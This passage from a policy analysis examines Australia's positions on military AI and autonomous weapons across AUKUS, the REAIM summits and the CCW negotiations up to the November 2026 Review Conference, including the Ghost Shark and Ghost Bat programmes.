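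The author, giving a personal view, argues that published Australian doctrine does not resolve the question. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while Britain's rules refer to "appropriate human oversight". Australia has not chosen a formula, so in practice its commanders work to whichever one the ally has built into the tool. The difference in wording is small and probably matters little, but the training, checks and record-keeping behind each phrase could differ a lot, and a commander cannot work those out in ninety seconds.

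As a remedy, the article proposes that before approval the operator read out the model's name, its confidence score and where its data came from, and that the commander acknowledge each. Staff would flag a recommendation if an ally supplied it or if the model had recently been updated. A second officer would have to agree to the riskier strikes. The article also recommends that Defence repeat its legal review of a decision aid when the aid's model changes.

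That last proposal conflicts with what AUKUS has been trying to achieve. The partners are proudest of retraining a model in the field and handing it to an ally within a mission. Each retraining makes the test results and legal advice for the old version a less reliable guide to the new one. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, Gerald Mako writes that the three countries certify autonomous software differently, and that engineers may update AI components faster than anyone can validate them. He adds that two versions of a system could behave differently in the same waters because the partners share data unevenly. Mako suggests that the partners agree when an autonomous system may operate without direct human oversight, and write this into the undersea project from the start.

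Shared testing standards would help with much of this. A partner could accept an updated model if the ally that retrained it had run an agreed set of tests and sent the results with the software. One Australian scientist said of the woodland trial that the engineers already exchange models "through common standards", but that seems to refer to technical compatibility. The partners have not said publicly whether they have also agreed on how well a model must perform.

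### The first two REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are larger and more open than AUKUS, which has three members and does much of its work in secret. Companies, academics and campaigners attend the summits alongside governments. Australia has endorsed the outcome of all three summits.

| Summit | Outcome text | Endorsers | Australia | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
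| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 later | Yes, date unclear | Yes | No | No |

The Call to Action was a general statement that countries should use military AI responsibly and that people must remain accountable for decisions. It added little of substance to the draft Declaration, which Washington released at the same summit. Its advantage was broader support, with more than sixty countries backing it, including China, as IET's *Autonomous military AI tested responsibly by Ministry of Defence* noted. China has never endorsed the Declaration. Critics objected that the Call was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict.

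The Blueprint for Action was more specific. Its endorsers agreed that humans should keep control of the actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, a commitment dropped from the Declaration a year earlier. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the text.

### A Coruña

The outcome of the third summit, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, has 28 paragraphs and reads more like a checklist for a defence ministry. Several of its recommendations go further than the Declaration's ten measures. Governments should:

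- keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a way to report incidents;
- protect data from poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the material a model learns from;
- consider assessing the legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessment as conditions change;
- name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- consider arrangements for talking to other states in a crisis, to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

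The endorsers also agreed that AI decision aids should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as the task and the operator's training and fatigue. This restores some of what the Declaration lost when its drafters removed the phrase about human judgment. The passage is the most relevant to the commander with ninety seconds, although it sets no minimum level of human involvement. In another paragraph, the endorsers warned that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it, and named artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

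Although *Pathways to Action* is longer than the Declaration, it is weaker in other ways, and a government that wanted to do as little as possible would find it easier to follow. Its endorsers "invite" governments and others to act, where the Declaration's wording is "States should". It does not mention deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways, automation bias or nuclear weapons. Sharing information about national policies is voluntary and subject to national security, while the Declaration's endorsers said that they "will" release appropriate information.

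Australia had a small part in the thinking behind the document. Its endorsers took note of *Responsible by Design*, a report by an international expert commission on REAIM, and adopted the report's central idea that developers should build in legal and ethical compliance from the start. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, who then ran the Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems, sat on the commission's Expert Advisory Group. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described Hepworth as the group's only representative of Australia's military or government. Someone who fields these systems therefore helped to shape the advice, but Hepworth's role did not commit the government to follow it.

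By the close of the summit, 35 of the 85 participating countries, including Britain, had endorsed the text, and the United States and China had declined, according to Particle News' *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, among them Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, so at least ten states joined after the close. Australia may have been one of them, but the public record does not settle this. The news report named only a few of the 35, not including Australia, and the Spanish list has no dates.

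The United States does not appear to have published a reason for staying out either. The most likely explanation is the change of administration, since the United States endorsed the first two texts under President Biden, and the Trump administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks. This is an inference from the administration's general policy, and American officials may also have objected to something in the text.

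### How independent was Australia's choice?

Australia's endorsement of *Pathways to Action* showed that it does not simply copy Washington on military AI. The United States, its main ally, had declined to support the text. Australia also depended on the United States for submarines, and AUKUS had only just come through an American review. If Australia did sign late, it probably knew the American position when it decided.

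Endorsing the text was still an easy choice. Britain, the other AUKUS partner, endorsed it too, as did most of Western Europe and several of Australia's Asian partners. Six months before the summit, Australia had told the UN that REAIM was one of the "preeminent forums" on the subject, so refusing would have been harder to explain than endorsing. The text is non-binding, and Defence's own policy, published the following month, overlapped with much of it. There is also no sign that the decision hurt Australia's standing in Washington. Less than four months later, Marles announced the undersea project alongside the American and British defence ministers.

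## Australia's position on binding rules for autonomous weapons

The Declaration and the REAIM texts do not prohibit any weapon. Discussions of rules that could do so take place mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981. It has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The convention is a framework whose five protocols set limits on weapons such as landmines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Many governments now want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapon systems.

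CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Disputes over procedure also reduce the time for debate. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. At later preparatory talks, Panama complained that states had turned consensus into a veto, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

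In 2023 the parties told their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore draft rules without first deciding whether they would be legally binding. It worked mostly on a "two-tier" approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the others, for example by limiting what they may attack, where and for how long.

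### What Australia said from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Australia's view was that "the time is not yet ripe" for a treaty, but that year it joined the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group. The sponsors drew the articles' prohibitions from existing international humanitarian law. One would have barred autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which are already unlawful. The articles would therefore mainly have clarified states' existing duties.

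Australia also made a submission in 2024 to the UN Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons. By then the argument was partly about where to hold the talks. The General Assembly in New York decides by vote, so a majority there could start treaty negotiations over the objections of the military powers. That year the Assembly arranged informal consultations, and supporters of the expert group feared that a rival process would follow.

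When those consultations opened on 12 May 2025, Australia spoke for itself and 20 other states, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025), the states said that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They argued that the expert group had the military, technical and legal expertise and the best chance of reaching an outcome every state could accept. They added that many of them had made the same point in their submissions to the Secretary-General.

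On 5 September 2025, Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 states, that the draft text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to begin. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists France, Germany and New Zealand among those states, but not Australia. Nine of the 20 countries that Australia had spoken for in May signed the statement.

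The 42 states also proposed to negotiate inside the CCW, so Australia's preference for that forum cannot explain why it did not join them. France and Germany saw no conflict between the two statements and joined both. Australia disagreed with them about whether it was time to negotiate at all, and its position on that had apparently not changed since 2023. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Britain also stayed out, so Australia remained close to most of the allies with which it had sponsored the draft articles.

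Later that month, Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the UN Security Council that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines" (Byrne 2026, *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*). Her statement rules out much less than the ban it seems to support, because under Australia's "system of control", a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has already made the decision.

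Australia's *Working paper* (2025) for the November 2025 meeting is its clearest statement of confidence in the CCW. In it, Australia described the CCW as "equipped to address new weapons technologies" and promised to do its utmost for a successful outcome in the expert group. It also demanded an end to the "obstructionist tactics" that had cut the meeting short. Australia neither offered to negotiate a treaty nor opposed one in the paper.

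### Is Australia among the 76 states?

By 4 September 2026, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the expert group's text, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the treaty's members. The count comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project within the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

Australia is probably not one of the 76 states. It did not join the statement of September 2025, and its paper two months later stopped short of the same commitment. It may still have been counted, because a state could also qualify through a remark during a meeting, and only five countries spoke more often than Australia at the group's session in March 2026. Although Australia has been one of the most active participants in these talks, it has said little about what outcome they should produce.

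Australia's votes in the General Assembly might help to settle where it stands on binding rules. The Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 156 states supported that year's text, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the total for 2026. Given this broad support, Australia most likely voted yes in both years, but the totals do not show how individual countries voted. Its 2024 vote is harder to guess because that year's resolution created the New York consultations, which Australia was very wary of.

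The wording of the 2025 draft should have suited Australia because it kept the subject in Geneva. UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on CCW parties to finish the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations". Australia was not among the 21 original sponsors, although New Zealand and the Philippines were. If Australia voted for the draft, that vote is the closest it is known to have come to accepting that negotiations should follow.

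### The text of September 2026

The expert group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and its members adopted a text by consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The members agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems, after failing to do so for a decade. They also confirmed that international humanitarian law applies, that complying with it requires "control and human judgement", and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Other paragraphs of the text list ways to reduce risks such as bias.

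Consensus had a price. At the start of the final week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had welcomed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations. By the end of the week the negotiators had taken out several of its firmer provisions, according to delegates at a preparatory meeting on 8 September, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes:

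- the need for systems to be reliable and predictable, and for their actions to be traceable;
- legal reviews after somebody modifies a system;
- human authorisation of important changes to a system's mission or targets;
- ethical considerations;
- a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

Austria complained, without naming any countries, that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Delegates also disagreed about what remained in the text. France and Spain said it kept the two-tier structure, while Cuba listed that structure among the things lost and Brazil said the prohibitions had become weaker.

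Defence's Policy Settings cover reliability, traceability and repeated legal reviews, so Australia's forces already have to meet some of the standards that were deleted from the agreed text. The text does not require other countries to meet them. The United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) shows that Australia was on the speakers' list when the expert group discussed reviews and testing on 2 September, but it is unclear whether Australia resisted the deletions.

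### The decision of November 2026

The next step was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years. At the meeting on 8 September, governments set out what they wanted from it:

| State | Position on the next stage |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | A clear mandate to negotiate, preferably a binding instrument |
| France | A mandate that could be for negotiations, but open to whatever wins consensus |
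| Singapore | Open to options; a premature treaty without the main military powers would hardly be effective |
| Japan | More discussion, towards rules that can command consensus |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support |
| United States | Probably several more years of expert work, including on how existing law applies |
| Russia | More discussion, but no case for new restrictions |

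Australia did not speak in that discussion. Its earlier statements put it nearest to Japan and Britain.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). On 21 November, the governments committed only to developing rules by 2028 and left open whether those rules would be legally binding, as Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the compromise to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that Washington had proposed a five-year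 path to a non-binding agreement.

The experts now have a deadline and a task that goes beyond discussion, so "dead end", the phrase in Deen's headline, goes too far. But they have postponed the biggest question. A year earlier, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36 had warned that Russia, the United States or others might veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument. The objectors did not need to do either, because the other governments accepted a text that leaves both possibilities open. Article 36's complaint about Britain's silence applies equally to Australia.

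It is unclear from the public record what Australia argued for in November. The outcome suits its known position well, because the talks stay in the CCW, the military powers remain involved, and Australia still does not have to say whether it wants a treaty.

### Is existing law enough?

Australia's caution rests on the legal argument that existing law can govern autonomous weapons. A parliamentary committee examined this argument in an inquiry and reported in November 2024. The Department of Defence and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, supported the argument. The Australian Human Rights Commission objected that Article 36 reviews are opaque and that nobody enforces them, and that machines cannot judge proportionality. The committee sided with Defence and Liivoja. The government does not appear to have published a response.

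Defence and Liivoja were right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Every CCW party accepted this in September 2026, including those that most want a treaty. An army that releases a weapon it cannot direct at military targets breaks the law whether a soldier or a computer picks the target.

Existing law may still be insufficient. Its general rules do not specify how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, and governments fill the gap differently. Russia told the September meeting that states should choose their own forms of control. Norway said finding the limits of acceptable autonomy "remains ahead of us". Even the United States, which prefers to work from existing law, wanted more time to elaborate how the rules apply and when a modified system needs a new review. While states are still working out what the law requires, an Australian commander cannot simply look it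 up. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly criticised the agreed text for recalling general rules without giving developers and users specific guidance.

The Commission's complaint about secrecy is also justified, given how little Defence has released about its reviews. No international body checks whether a state has done a review or done it honestly, and many states do none. Australia argued in its November 2025 paper that reporting on CCW obligations "promotes trust and confidence", but there is no such reporting for Article 36 reviews. A treaty could at least oblige governments to confirm that a review took place and to repeat it after a significant change. It would not automatically end the secrecy, because governments would still want to protect the details of their weapons.

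The point about proportionality is harder to answer. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so it is difficult to see how anyone would program a machine to weigh them reliably. Defenders of existing law can reply that a commander, rather than the machine, can weigh them before launch if the weapon will operate briefly, in a small area, against a narrow class of targets. That judgment is easy for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles far out at sea.

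But the reply fails when a weapon searches for hours over a large area, because a bus or a fishing boat may arrive after the commander has decided. So the Commission's objection supports limits on time, area and type of target, which the restrictive tier of a treaty would contain, but it does not justify a ban on every autonomous weapon. A careful commander might derive those limits from existing law, but another could derive looser ones and claim to be just as compliant. The committee's conclusion therefore settles whether there is law, but not whether that law is precise enough.

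### What is at stake for Ghost Shark and Ghost Bat

Australia is also buying systems that new rules could affect. Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine that the American company Anduril makes for the Australian navy. The government ordered a fleet of them for A$1.7 billion in September 2025 and said they would carry out surveillance and strike missions. The first one came off the production line the following month.

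Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia to fly with crewed aircraft. In December 2025, one destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Boeing says the jet received authorisation to fire from a crewed E-7A Wedgetail, so it did not decide to attack by itself.

These facts show that both systems can navigate or manoeuvre with a good deal of independence and that the government wants at least one of them to be able to strike, but not that either is an autonomous weapon system. Neither the government nor the manufacturers appear to have said publicly whether the systems could select and attack targets by themselves.

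Byrne, an Australian campaigner, infers from Australia's policy that the country is "moving head first into unregulated AI warfare" and that the government seems unwilling to set any limits. "Unregulated" is wrong, since international humanitarian law and Article 36 reviews already applied when Byrne wrote, and Defence published the Policy Settings a month later. The claim about limits is better supported, because the Policy Settings require no minimum level of human involvement and so would not stop Defence from giving a later version of either system more freedom to attack.

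New rules would probably constrain Ghost Shark more than Ghost Bat. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle may be out of contact for long periods. If a protocol required a human to approve every significant change of target, Ghost Shark might have to surface for approval or break off the mission. A limit on how long a weapon may search would cause similar problems. Ghost Bat usually operates near a crewed aircraft whose crew could give approval, although an enemy could jam the link. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants, would hardly affect either vehicle if Australia used them against ships and aircraft.

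Australia already considered a treaty premature in 2023, before it ordered the Ghost Shark fleet, so the programmes do not necessarily drive its diplomacy. But the government now has a practical reason to avoid rules when it cannot yet judge whether its own equipment would comply with them.

### Working by consensus, or without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty also argue that voluntary texts such as the Declaration give governments something respectable to sign instead of binding rules. US policy gives this argument some support, since the United States wrote the Declaration and also wanted the CCW talks to end in a non-binding agreement. In 2025, Australia praised the Declaration and REAIM to the UN but would not say it was ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

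Other countries have endorsed the Declaration while also asking for a treaty. Austria led one of its working groups and is among the most insistent supporters of binding rules. France and Germany endorsed REAIM texts and still declared themselves ready to negotiate. The consensus rule, and the states prepared to use it, have done far more to delay a treaty than the Declaration has. The charge of delay is fairer against individual governments that point to voluntary work when asked about binding law, and Australia sometimes comes close to this.

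The best argument for Australia's patience, based on Singapore's point about who would be bound, is that Australia would have to obey a treaty's rules while a more heavily armed opponent did not. In the CCW, Russia, China and the United States have at least accepted a common description of these weapons and the need for human judgement.

However, Australia joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, even though the United States, Russia and China never did. Governments negotiated that treaty outside the CCW after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. In its November 2025 paper, Australia declared an "unwavering commitment" to the treaty and to ending the suffering that these mines cause. The example is less reassuring since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Still, the treaty reduced the use of mines for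 decades without the largest powers, so their absence does not make a ban pointless.

Australia could call for binding rules while insisting that the talks stay within the CCW in Geneva and proceed by consensus, as France and Germany have more or less done. Russia and the United States could still veto the rules, but one more close American ally would be on record as supporting them.

A majority of CCW parties might also try to call a conference on a new protocol without waiting for the rest. Article 8 of the convention allows this, as Panama has pointed out. The 70 parties that back negotiations would be enough if they all agreed to call one, though the conference would probably still work by consensus. Australia's objection to leaving the CCW would not apply to a conference held under the CCW's own rules, so Australia would need another reason to stay away.
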